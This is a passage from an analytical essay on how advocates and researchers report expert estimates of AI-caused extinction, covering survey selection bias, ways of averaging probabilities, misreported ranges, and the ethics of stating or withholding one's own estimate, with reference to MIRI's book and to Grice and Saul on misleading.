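The last row shows most clearly how the choice of respondents can determine the result. In February 2026, organisers surveyed the people attending a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave figures from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures to read, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading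 the memos, and that the results showed wide disagreement.

People who think AI is harmless rarely spend their careers making it safe, so a poll of safety researchers will overstate how worried informed people are. Ordinary machine learning has the opposite selection effect, because people convinced that advanced AI would probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to build it. Those who stay in the field have salaries and reputations that depend on the work being worthwhile. Two organisers of a protest group disagreed about how this affects the surveys. One thought that researchers understate the risk because they don't want to believe their profession could end the world. The other answered that they might just as well overstate it, since researchers in the field have been predicting the imminent arrival of powerful AI since 1956.

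No group is neutral, and each knows something the others may not. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, safety researchers know the arguments for catastrophe, and superforecasters know how often dramatic predictions fail. But as *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* makes clear, the superforecasters' record covers short time horizons, so it offers little direct evidence about the end of the century.

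Low response rates also make the spread of views uncertain. In 2022 Grace's team contacted about 4,271 researchers and got 738 responses, some of them partial. Of those who answered the relevant question, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Assuming for simplicity that all 738 answered it, about 354 people gave 10% or more. The true share among everyone contacted would be 8% (354 of 4,271) if none of the 3,533 others would have given 10% or more, and 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the responses alone cannot rule them out. Anyone who says "half of AI researchers" is assuming that those who answered resemble those who didn't. Field's survey had an even lower response rate of 10%.

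For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Such a project can show what the two sides disagree about, but not how common either view is, because the researchers decided how many of each to invite.

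### Turning many estimates into one

Even after choosing a group, an advocate has to summarise its answers. Suppose ten experts give these estimates of the same event:

1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 90%

The median of the ten estimates, the midpoint when they are in order, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by ten, is 162/10, or 16.2%. The ten estimates are invented, but their median and mean match those of the 1,321 researchers' answers in 2023. The 90% estimate makes up more than half of the sum. Without it, the mean falls to 72/9, or 8%, and the median stays at 5%.

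Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. Each probability p is converted into odds, p/(1 − p), so 90% becomes 9 and 1% becomes about 0.0101. The tenth root of the product of the ten odds is about 0.082, which converts back to a probability of 0.082/1.082, or about 7.6%. This method treats a move from 1% to 0.1% as roughly as large as a move from 90% to 99%, because each changes the odds about tenfold.

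| Estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5% | 7.6% | 16.2% |
| Without the 90% | 5% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% raised to 99.9% | 5% | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| One 1% lowered to 0.0001% | 5% | 3.2% | 16.1% |

The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are. This protects it from a careless answer, but it also means that a well-founded 90% counts for no more than 6% would. The mean suits someone who thinks any one of the ten could have the right model but can't tell which. One very high estimate raises the mean a lot, while a sceptic lowering an already very low estimate hardly changes it. The geometric mean responds strongly to both extremes, and a single answer of exactly zero makes it zero. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave that answer about extinction from AI, so anyone pooling the tournament's estimates this way has to drop or change those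 zeros.

The choice of averaging method matters with real estimates too. If the concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration count equally, the mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1.7%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares published aggregate forecasts of existential risk and finds that some differ more than tenfold. It relies instead on a personal estimate of 50% for the risk from AI by 2100, while calling that estimate poorly thought out.

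The same arithmetic applies to Herd's sentence about 99% and 1%, which he took to convey a chance of roughly 50%. If half the experts hold each view, all three methods give 50%. But if one expert in ten says 99% and nine say 1%, the mean is 10.8%, the geometric mean of odds is about 2.5% and the median is 1%. Herd's sentence would be true in both cases, because "some" and "others" don't specify how many experts hold each view. In the earlier example of ten invented experts, the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates is 45.5%, nearly three times the mean and nine times the median.

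Ignorance about a probability does not make it 50%. Herd could reply that he meant the figure only as a loose way to convey ignorance, but he relied on it when he argued that the spread would alarm people enough. The surveys support a much lower figure. Whether he is right about the public therefore depends on how people react to a risk nearer 5% or 15%, which is still a terrible risk of human extinction but sounds very different from 50%.

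### Misreported ranges

Advocates who do report a range can get it badly wrong. In October 2024, a protest group planning to blockade OpenAI's office said in a press release that, in polls of AI experts, building human-level AI carried a "14-30%" chance of causing human extinction. One of the group's own organisers explained that the 14% was a mean from Grace's survey of AI researchers, and the 30% was a median from a much smaller survey of people working on long-term AI risk. A mean and a median cannot sensibly mark the two ends of a range, even when they come from the same people. The organiser publicly made this objection and added that the smaller survey had a self-selection problem.

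The two groups were also asked about different events. In 2021, 44 people were asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Their median answer was 30%, but that outcome could happen even if humanity survived. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which reported this smaller survey, wondered whether knowing who was running it had influenced the answers. Comparing medians would have given a range from 5% for AI researchers to 30% for the risk specialists. That range is wider than the press release's, and its lower figure is about a third of the press release's. It would still need a note about the difference in the questions.

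The maker of a tool for searching 392 podcast episodes, mostly about AI safety, gave another range, "10 to 99%", to show how much the safety community disagrees. The AI safety communicator Robert Miles was at 90–99%, and the philosopher Will MacAskill was at 10–20%, which the maker described as among the lowest estimates "in serious circles". A reader objected that this excluded many people with lower estimates and implied that they weren't serious. The maker agreed that the wording was sloppy and that the range covered only the people on those podcasts.

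A range is especially vulnerable to this kind of selection because it depends only on the two most extreme estimates, so adding people can widen it but never narrow it. The philosopher David Thorstad, pressed for a figure in 2021, put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%. Including him would move the lower end from 10% almost to zero.

Specialists make similar mistakes when they compare a personal estimate with a survey. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced AIRO, it contrasted LEAP's 2% estimate for 2050 with what it called Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Amodei had put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", while LEAP's experts were estimating the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity. Amodei and the experts may really disagree, but the comparison can't show by how much because their estimates are for different outcomes.

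Some sceptics are missing from every range because they give no number. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has said only that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by asteroid. The blog *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nobody should make such forecasts, because there is too little evidence to support them. Advocates can report that position in words, but they can't include it in a median or mean.

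## Whether honesty requires advocates to state their own estimate

An advocate could report the spread with great care, naming the group and giving the median, and still leave out that she herself expects everyone to die. Yams thought this kind of message dishonest when it comes from people who are sure. The argument behind that complaint has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An advocate should not leave her listeners with a false belief about what she thinks.
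2. If she is far more worried than the spread suggests and reports only the spread, her listeners will form a false belief about what she thinks.
3. So she should tell them her own view.

Most people who think honesty requires advocates to state their own estimates also think candour is effective, and they tend to argue for both claims at once. These claims should be kept separate, because an advocate could have a duty to be candid even if candour reduced her influence.

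### Soares on courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people who worry about AI, especially those who work in policy, to say what they actually believe, loudly and often. He wrote the essay a few months before his book came out, partly to ask for pre-orders.

He advises advocates not to seem ashamed of thinking that AI might kill everyone, because listeners are good at reading social cues and will learn to treat the idea as shameful. He adds that advocates need not present the concern as fringe, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers say there is a real problem. If someone is dismissive, he suggests asking what that person knows that these experts don't.

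He also describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe out humanity, which he thought could start in as little as three years.

Soares's other evidence is the praise his book received before publication. Of the seven national security professionals he recalled approaching, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the famous people he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction did not reply. Most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book in private. A LessWrong moderator, announcing that the site would feature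 the essay, found it only moderately convincing because authors look for strong endorsements, not a representative sample. People can also endorse a book without sharing its estimate. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified statement, said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction but still recommended precautions.

The essay's hardest case is SB 1047, a California bill that, by Soares's account, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say that AI threatens extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares's who had helped with the drafting concluded that his advice was dead wrong, because even the mild bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares instead blamed the bill's mildness.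 Politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were describing AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and he thought it looked "fishy" for people who expected everyone to die to ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. In the comments, he recalled, with some uncertainty, expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation.

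Soares suspects that many people keep quiet, even if candour works, because they mistake their own discomfort at saying something for evidence that others would react badly to it. Someone who does speak up but sounds embarrassed may get a bad reaction to the embarrassment and wrongly conclude that the audience rejected the idea. This is a plausible account of how a community could misjudge the public for years, but it is hard to check, because people who stay quiet never find out how their listeners would have reacted, and Soares is not free to share all the details of his meetings.

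### What counts as courage

When readers asked what he wanted people to say, Soares gave examples. He approves of calling the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky" and saying that humanity should stay out of it, and of telling a listener that AI is his most likely cause of death. He also approves of an AI developer who admits that ideally every AI company, including his own, would shut down. He disapproves of someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but warns only about terrorists making bioweapons, and of someone who thinks the danger is substantial but argues that even a very small chance deserves attention.

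None of the sentences he approves of contains a percentage. The sentences he disapproves of are bad only when the speaker doesn't believe they describe the main danger. A biologist who worries most about bioweapons could honestly use the first of these.

Soares thinks that numbers can even keep advocates from getting across what they believe. If an official asks how bad things look and an advocate can't decide between the people who say 25% and the people who say 90%, she may convey only hesitation, even though she is quite sure that companies are being reckless. Soares would have her start with the recklessness. He adds that someone who puts the chance of disaster fairly low only because she expects humanity to change course should still say that its present course leads to disaster, which is close to giving a conditional estimate in words.

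Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that anyone he knew sounded hesitant in front of officials because of the difference between a 25% and a 90% estimate of doom. Another participant objected that someone whose estimate is 25% can't honestly just say "this should stop", because many ways of stopping could make things worse. He compared this demand to that of Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would follow. If he is right, honesty requires different messages from different people, and some of those messages will need many qualifications.

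Shlegeris agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but he disliked the advice to treat the danger as obvious. Listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, or feel unable to ask for reasons. He prefers to state his concerns plainly and point out which ones people are likely to dispute. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend something seemed obvious when it didn't.

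Others thought that whether the advice was sound depended on the date. One person who helped write a report, mostly in 2023, recalled fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). This person thought that pushing beyond a certain point would have been counterproductive then, but no longer was by 2025. Soares's friend who worked on SB 1047 similarly cautioned that courage working in 2025 does not show it would have worked in 2023. A critic in the comments couldn't see who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, and thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved.

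One campaigner moved towards Soares's position during about a year at PauseAI, a protest group. The campaigner had expected to recruit people through other complaints about AI and persuade them about the risk of extinction later. PauseAI got its material shared in "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, but nobody responded. The campaigner now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does.

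### Hiding a view and lying about it

Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons for speaking openly about extinction in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* (2025), an online supplement to their book. They argue that hiding one's real concern behind talk of job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use is dishonest, and that people are good at noticing. They think hiding it is probably also unnecessary, because officials have responded better to direct conversation. They add that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorists won't stop anyone building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* adds that candour protects MIRI's reputation as "straight shooters".

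Only the first of the four reasons concerns honesty, and it is partly a prediction about getting caught. More importantly, all four are reasons to mention extinction, and Herd's proposed sentence does so by giving the range of expert opinion on whether everyone will die. An advocate could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say here and still report only that range.

Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt to AGI development, made a more direct accusation in 2023. They had met many people who wished that AGI progress would stop, thought this infeasible, and so argued in public for weaker measures without revealing their wish. Leahy and Gabe wrote that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the intention. They named Christiano as the "loudest silence". Christiano answered, in the comments on *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*,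 that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views and that he often said slower development would reduce the risk. (He had published his estimates of 20% and 46% that spring. The silence they complained of was about stopping AI, not about the size of the danger.)

A reader replied that this isn't how people use the word "lie", and that "mislead" would have been fairer. The reader gave the example of someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. She isn't being dishonest so long as she doesn't deny wanting $20.

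Philosophers have closely studied the difference between lying and misleading. In his lectures on logic and conversation, Paul Grice explained how people communicate things their sentences don't literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes telling them as much as the conversation requires. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. The reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice called this kind of message an implicature, and it can be false even when everything the speaker says is true.

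Suppose a listener asks an advocate how dangerous superintelligence would be, and she answers only that experts differ widely. The listener will assume that she would have given a firm opinion if she had one, and will infer that she is unsure. If she is 95% sure of catastrophe, her answer has misled the listener even though it is true.

Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them. On her account, roughly, a liar says something she believes to be false in a setting where she is vouching for its truth, while someone who misleads conveys a falsehood without saying it. Her example is a man who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy and has cooked with peanut oil. When the guest asks whether there are peanuts in the food, the man could lie, or he could truthfully reply that he didn't put any peanuts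 in. Saul finds it absurd to think that he behaves any better by choosing the true sentence. She allows for exceptions, such as courtrooms, where it is the lawyers' job to ask further questions.

So Leahy and Gabe probably chose the wrong word, but if Saul is right, this doesn't help the people they accused, because an advocate can't defend a misleading answer by pointing out that each word of it was accurate.

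### Where the premises hold

The first premise is too strong if it covers every false belief that an advocate could have corrected. Listeners may make many wrong assumptions about her, and she can't correct them all. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller showed how far such a duty could extend when he replied to Soares that people who believe AI companies threaten everyone's children must also have the courage to call the people who run and staff those companies evil. Several commenters who shared his fears refused, some because they thought the word inaccurate and others because they thought it would end any useful conversation. An advocate who privately agreed with Miller would deceive nobody by leaving that judgement out of a talk about alignment, because such a talk gives no impression of what she thinks of anyone's character.

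A narrower premise is easier to defend. An advocate should not mislead people about her own view, either by what she says or by how she chooses to say it. Under this premise, she may not deny her view or give answers that steer people away from it, but she need not bring it up.

The second premise holds only under three conditions. First, the advocate's own estimate must be far from the expert estimates she reports. An advocate at 7% who reports that the median AI researcher says 5% misleads nobody, but one at 95% may mislead people badly. Second, the audience must not already know her view. Few people who know the title of Soares's book will think he is undecided because he mentions a survey. Third, the setting must make the range sound like her own opinion, which is more likely in an interview about her fears than in a lecture on survey methods. The premise also applies to optimists. A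 company scientist who thinks the risk is negligible, but tells a worried audience only that experts disagree, gives them a false idea of what he thinks.

Herd claimed that an accurate report of other people's opinions is as honest as a report of one's own. This is right in that both reports can be true, since they are about different things. But his wording matters, because it affects who "we" seems to be. "We collectively just don't know", following a sentence about experts at 99% and 1%, is fairly clearly about humanity, or at least about experts. "We're really not sure", from someone the host has just introduced as a member of MIRI, sounds like a report of MIRI's opinion. Yams's objection is therefore strong against the second wording but weak against the first.

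Reporting only the range of expert views could mislead a listener who had asked for the speaker's own opinion. Grice pointed out that speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, without contradicting themselves. The advocate can say, "Experts disagree widely, and I'm among the most worried." This conveys the full range and removes the false impression without giving a number. An advocate in the middle of the range could say so too.

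The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its third line. An advocate must not report only the spread of expert views if doing so would mislead people about her own. She can add her view in words, give a labelled estimate, or say openly that she would rather not give her opinion. The premises don't require her to begin with her own view, repeat it more often than the evidence, or express it as a percentage. A percentage might even mislead more than words if she doesn't explain which of her several estimates it is.

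Leahy and Gabe also argue that the apparent spread of opinion is distorted when people keep their views private. They said that outsiders often told them they were a minority voice, because people who privately agreed with them wouldn't say so. A commenter with some knowledge of policy staff thought that putting the risk of extinction above 10% would sound much less strange if fifty people at well-known organisations said it openly, instead of Yudkowsky alone. Anyone who wants to report an accurate spread, including Herd, depends on other people revealing their estimates. But people could do that in a confidential survey, so the need for accuracy is not much of a reason to announce a figure in every interview. Campaigners also can't assume that silent people agree with them. Another commenter doubted that many of those whom Leahy and Gabe criticised thought the risk would exceed 10% without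 a halt, since many of them believed that other policies could bring it below that.

### Four speakers

An advocate has the least freedom when an interviewer asks for her own P(doom). She may give a number, describe her view in words, or openly decline to answer. If she cites a survey result and lets the interviewer take it for her own opinion, she misleads him. A full answer can be short. Hinton, for example, gave his own estimate of more than 50% and then a lower one that takes account of other people's views.

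The honesty of "I don't know" is harder to judge. At *Senate Hearing 118-25*, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who led the research institute RAND, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. According to a commenter on *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Matheny said he didn't know and called it a really difficult question. He then turned to measures that would help whether AGI was near or far, such as third-party tests and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. The commenter thought this did not accurately summarise Matheny's beliefs, but was guessing what those beliefs were. Another commenter called it a stretch to describe "I don't know" as lying. The answer is true if the speaker has no settled estimate, but it misleads if the speaker would readily say in private that catastrophe is more likely than not, because the senator is asking for that kind of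 judgement.

Perjury law allows answers that are true but misleading. In 1973 the US Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. When a lawyer asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one too. The court held that the lawyer should have pressed him. Senators have only a few minutes each to question a witness, so they can't press for long. An advocate who has come to warn them about extinction shouldn't take advantage of that to avoid giving a personal estimate.

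Speakers may usually keep their estimates to themselves if nobody asks for them. According to the same commenter who wanted fifty people to speak up, many policy staff who worry most about an AI takeover talk to officials about bioweapons instead. The commenter believed that most of them do consider bioweapons a real danger, and saw a clear difference between not volunteering a bigger worry and denying it when asked "point-blank". The commenter still found the practice disturbing, because officials might get no serious warning until too late. Some staff also pressured newcomers to stay quiet, fearing that a clumsy meeting would spoil an idea for everyone who proposed it later.

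Advocates who worry most about superintelligence mislead people when they stay silent about it and present bioweapons as the main reason to worry. An expert invited to discuss laboratory security with a committee can leave out superintelligence without giving a false impression. But if the committee has invited her to explain what is dangerous about AI, it will assume she is describing the dangers she considers greatest. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made a similar complaint about Jack Clark of Anthropic. He thought Clark told Congress many helpful things but passed up chances to inform its members and stressed lesser concerns. He also accused Anthropic of hiding how bad it knew things to be. Readers can check the first charge against the testimony, but the second depends on what people at Anthropic privately believed.

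If a spokesperson is less worried than her organisation's leaders, the honesty argument counts against giving their alarming figure as her own. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the leaders are nearly certain of it. She can truthfully write that the leaders expect this without adding her own view, because readers of an official statement don't expect it to list every employee's opinion. She can't truthfully say "I expect it", and "we expect it" could mislead by including her, just as "we're not sure" could mislead by including her leaders. If a journalist asks for her own number, she can give 40% as a personal view or explain that she is speaking only for the organisation. It helps that MIRI, according to Yams, labels statements by who holds them, and that it published Thiergart's dissent from its strategy alongside the strategy itself.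 But if most of the staff were at 40%, even "MIRI thinks" would give a false picture, and the organisation would have to say whose view it meant.

An official who summarises the evidence for a legislature owes its members an accurate account of what other people think. They haven't asked for her opinion and would reasonably object to finding it mixed in with the surveys. Her duty not to mislead applies to the evidence. If she deleted the word "extinction" from her summary because colleagues found it embarrassing, as some evidently wanted done in the 2023 report, members would get a false idea of what researchers fear, whatever her own estimate was. If a member asks what she herself thinks, she could say that her role prevents her from answering, but if she does answer, she shouldn't offer the median as her own opinion.

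## Whether a confident message misrepresents expert disagreement

An advocate can be honest about her own opinion and still give her audience a false idea of everyone else's. Laid out in steps, Herd's worry about MIRI is this:

1. Lay listeners tend to take a specialist's claim as what specialists in general think.
2. The claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone is a minority view, even among specialists who worry about AI.
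3. So an advocate who makes that claim without qualification misinforms lay listeners about the field.

MIRI's readers might overestimate how many experts agree with it, even if nobody lies and MIRI is right about AI. That would matter because people who can't judge the technical arguments have little to go on except how many informed people accept them.

The evidence for the first premise is anecdotal. The reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* remembered the one-sentence statement of 2023, hoped the book would make clear why "experts are so concerned about AI", and was disappointed. In its description of the book, the publisher encourages that hope by calling Yudkowsky and Soares two of the field's earliest researchers and mentioning the "hundreds of AI luminaries" who signed the statement.

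MacAskill tells a story that fits the premise better, though it concerns a policy rather than a probability. He was trying to interest someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. He failed because this person equated AI safety with stopping AI development, and was annoyed by what they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was a big factor. If he is right, the article helped lead a potential funder to mistake Yudkowsky's proposal for the goal of the whole field.

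The second premise has better support. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, writes that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence could take over the world and would be inclined to, but that most researchers have "important disagreements with MIRI". They tend to expect several competing AI systems that improve gradually enough for people to learn from the early ones, and they are divided over whether a takeover would end in extinction. Herd had already observed, in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, that MIRI's estimate of over 90% is at odds with almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk. He named Christiano and Rohin Shah, who he said had certainly grappled with the strongest arguments for pessimism and still gave much lower estimates.

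A commenter on Herd's post suggested that the gap arises because many alignment researchers, perhaps most, would give over 80% to some or most of the claims about advanced AI on which MIRI's case depends, while people at MIRI give over 95% to all of them. If the case depended on five independent claims, giving each one 80% would put the chance that all five are true at 0.8⁵, or 33%. Giving each one 95% would put it at 77%. The real claims are not independent, which narrows the gap, but people who agree about most of them can still reach very different estimates for the conclusion.

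The survey figures also support this premise, but imperfectly, because most are not conditional on superintelligence being built. A researcher who thinks nobody will build it this century could put the risk at 1% and still agree with the book's title.

### What the title claims

How far *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* departs from the field depends partly on what "it" means, and the book's defenders give different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in the book that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing, *Book review*). *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) argues that people should judge the book's title by this narrower claim. On Raemon's reading, someone who expects the understanding of AI to improve dramatically before anyone builds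 superintelligence does not disagree with the book.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, defines "it" even more narrowly, as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier answered in the comments that such a system can take over the world by definition, but she doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Raemon that the authors clearly meant something broader. He compared the defence to a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim was that everyone would die if people built superintelligence directly with scaled-up versions of present methods and no better understanding. The bold claim was that, on the present course, superintelligence will kill everyone unless there is a miracle or a long pause. Greenblatt expects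 weaker AI systems to help people enormously before anyone builds superintelligence, so he expects people to be using different methods by then. Raemon admitted that the defence was a little like a motte and bailey, but thought the words "anything like" meant that the modest claim would still apply after ordinary progress in understanding AI.

Greenblatt has the stronger argument. The title doesn't mention techniques, so a person who sees it in a shop window will read it as the bold claim. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the bold claim to justify their policy. If ordinary progress were likely to make superintelligence safe in time, the modest claim could still be true, but the world would not need to halt AI development.

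"Everyone dies" is also less precise than it looks. Greenblatt guessed that if AI took over, the chance of it killing literally every human was about 30%, though he expected most people to die and thought the outcome terrible either way. Soares replied that he thought survival less likely than Greenblatt did, but that he would also count more outcomes as death, such as AI turning people into something as different from humans as dogs are from wolves, or selling digital copies of them to aliens. He thought a caveat about aliens would only confuse people in a title. That is fair, but the reviewer in *Book Review* assured readers that the authors mean "everyone dies" very literally.

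The same reviewer, who otherwise agreed with the book's central claim, would put "probably" before "dies". Collier would weaken the title further. She objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that present plans will fail, not that they might, and said she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. MacAskill, who thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, such as 1–40%, said he would not disagree at all with a book whose message was that the risk is worryingly high. He believed Christiano, Shlegeris and Greenblatt broadly shared his view of the situation. Rewording the title in this way would replace a claim that few specialists accept with one that many accept.

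Some people who found the book overconfident did not consider this a serious fault. Neel Nanda, who researches how to interpret AI systems, thought the authors were defending a probability above 98%. He thought a probability above 20% would be much easier to defend and would justify many of the same actions, but he saw no "great epistemic sin" in their saying what they believed. The reviewer in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* was not persuaded of the thesis but would happily recommend the book to lay readers. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Peter Wildeford found the claims overconfident but considered the book "a much-needed missing piece".

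### How long a signature lasts

MIRI's defenders can deny that the book makes any claim about the field. Its cover has two names on it, and as yams told Herd, "MIRI represents MIRI". Readers of a signed newspaper column don't assume the columnist speaks for all journalists. Even MacAskill, who feared the book might make readers give up hope or neglect easier ways to reduce the risk, added that fear of causing defeatism doesn't justify misleading people about one's own views. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thought the only question that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct.

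The comparison with a columnist is weaker for scientists, because people consult scientists for what their profession knows. When a doctor warns that a drug is lethal, patients assume that other doctors would say the same. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, believes that most non-technical people, including journalists, who hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment science lead assume it is an expert estimate. He offers no evidence for this, but the job title encourages the assumption.

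The wording also affects whether a listener knows whose opinion it is. In his post, Hubinger, the alignment lead in question, attributed the possibility to a group ("We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!") and the number to himself, writing "I personally think" before the figure. Shendruk quoted both sentences accurately, but a few lines later she wrote about "the greater than 10% chance" that AI will destroy humanity without saying whose estimate it was. If a careful writer can drop "I personally think" within a few paragraphs, headline writers will drop it sooner. The book's title doesn't include "we think", so anyone who repeats it without naming the authors is stating it as a fact.

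Journalists' preferences make this worse. Boykoff (2007) studied US newspaper and television coverage of climate change from 1988 to 2004 and found that journalists' preference for personalities, drama and novelty influenced which authorities they relied on and how they balanced them. A named person who expects everyone to die fits all three preferences better than the median estimate from a survey does.

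Opponents have their own reasons to treat one signed opinion as the field's. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. They found no single text that unites the AI safety community, so they responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to "a canonical case for AI doom", and told readers they were doing so. Someone who finds their rebuttal convincing may still think it also answers Collier's and MacAskill's worries, which don't depend on the book's thesis.

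It would be unfair to blame the authors for every careless summary, since they can't control what others write. But they can foresee that people will repeat a short, unqualified sentence without naming them. Putting their names on the claim helps readers of the book, or of a review that discusses whose view it is, recognize it as the authors' own view, but it helps people who see only the title much less.

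### Claims about other people

Advocates who defend candour about their own views sometimes also describe what others believe, and signing a message as their own opinion doesn't keep those descriptions from misrepresenting experts. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* reminds speakers how "widely supported" the key elements of their concern are. In the comments, Soares went further, writing that he didn't think "most anyone who's studied the issues" believes the danger is really small, even among people who disagree with him a lot.

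Commenters quickly offered exceptions. One pointed to Quintin Pope, whom Herd had also mentioned, and recalled him giving a P(doom) of around 1%. Another said they had met educated sceptics whose estimates were 1% or lower, and suggested deleting the sentence because Soares's argument didn't need it. Soares replied that he had written "most anyone" instead of "anyone" because there were exceptions.

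There are too many exceptions for that to help. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less. Soares could say that "danger" covers more than extinction, or that one in 400 is not small when everyone's life is at stake. But his readers would be unlikely to guess from his sentence that so many people who had studied the question gave such a low number.

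Soares made a similar leap in a post that Raemon quoted. After acknowledging that people in AI disagree about whether complicated safety plans will succeed, he wrote that "it seems we all agree that the status quo is insane". MacAskill agrees, in even stronger language. But "we all" cannot include the 43% of Field's respondents who thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks.

An advocate's sincerity is good evidence of her own beliefs but no evidence of her colleagues'. If she says that experts share her alarm, she is making a factual claim about them and should check it as carefully as Herd would want her to check the range of expert views.

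### When reporting disagreement misleads

An advocate trying to avoid this mistake could make the opposite one and overstate expert disagreement, as American newspapers did with climate change. For *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled every sixth news story from a chronological list of global warming coverage in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* between 1988 and 2002. They classified the 340 stories that dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing and that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the Boykoffs thought closest to the science. About 6% emphasised doubt, and 6% gave only the case for a human contribution.

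The Boykoffs concluded that balance had become a bias, because reporters following a rule meant to ensure fairness had amplified a small group of sceptics. The study measured what newspapers printed, so it doesn't show how much the coverage changed readers' beliefs.

In AI, too, an advocate can misrepresent expert opinion by giving two sides equal weight. The surveys found far more experts near 1% than near 99%, and in the tournament, three-quarters of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or less. Herd's "some experts think 99%, others think 1%" would therefore exaggerate support for MIRI's position, which is the reverse of what Herd intended, and would leave out everyone in between.

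More fundamentally, the comparison fails because experts don't agree on the probability that AI will kill everyone. Experts who have studied the question for months still differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The Boykoffs could call equal treatment biased because most climate scientists agreed that humans were contributing to global warming, as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change set out. Reporting wide disagreement about human-caused warming in 2002 therefore misdescribed the science. Wide disagreement about P(doom) does exist, so an advocate can't dismiss a request to mention it as "false balance".

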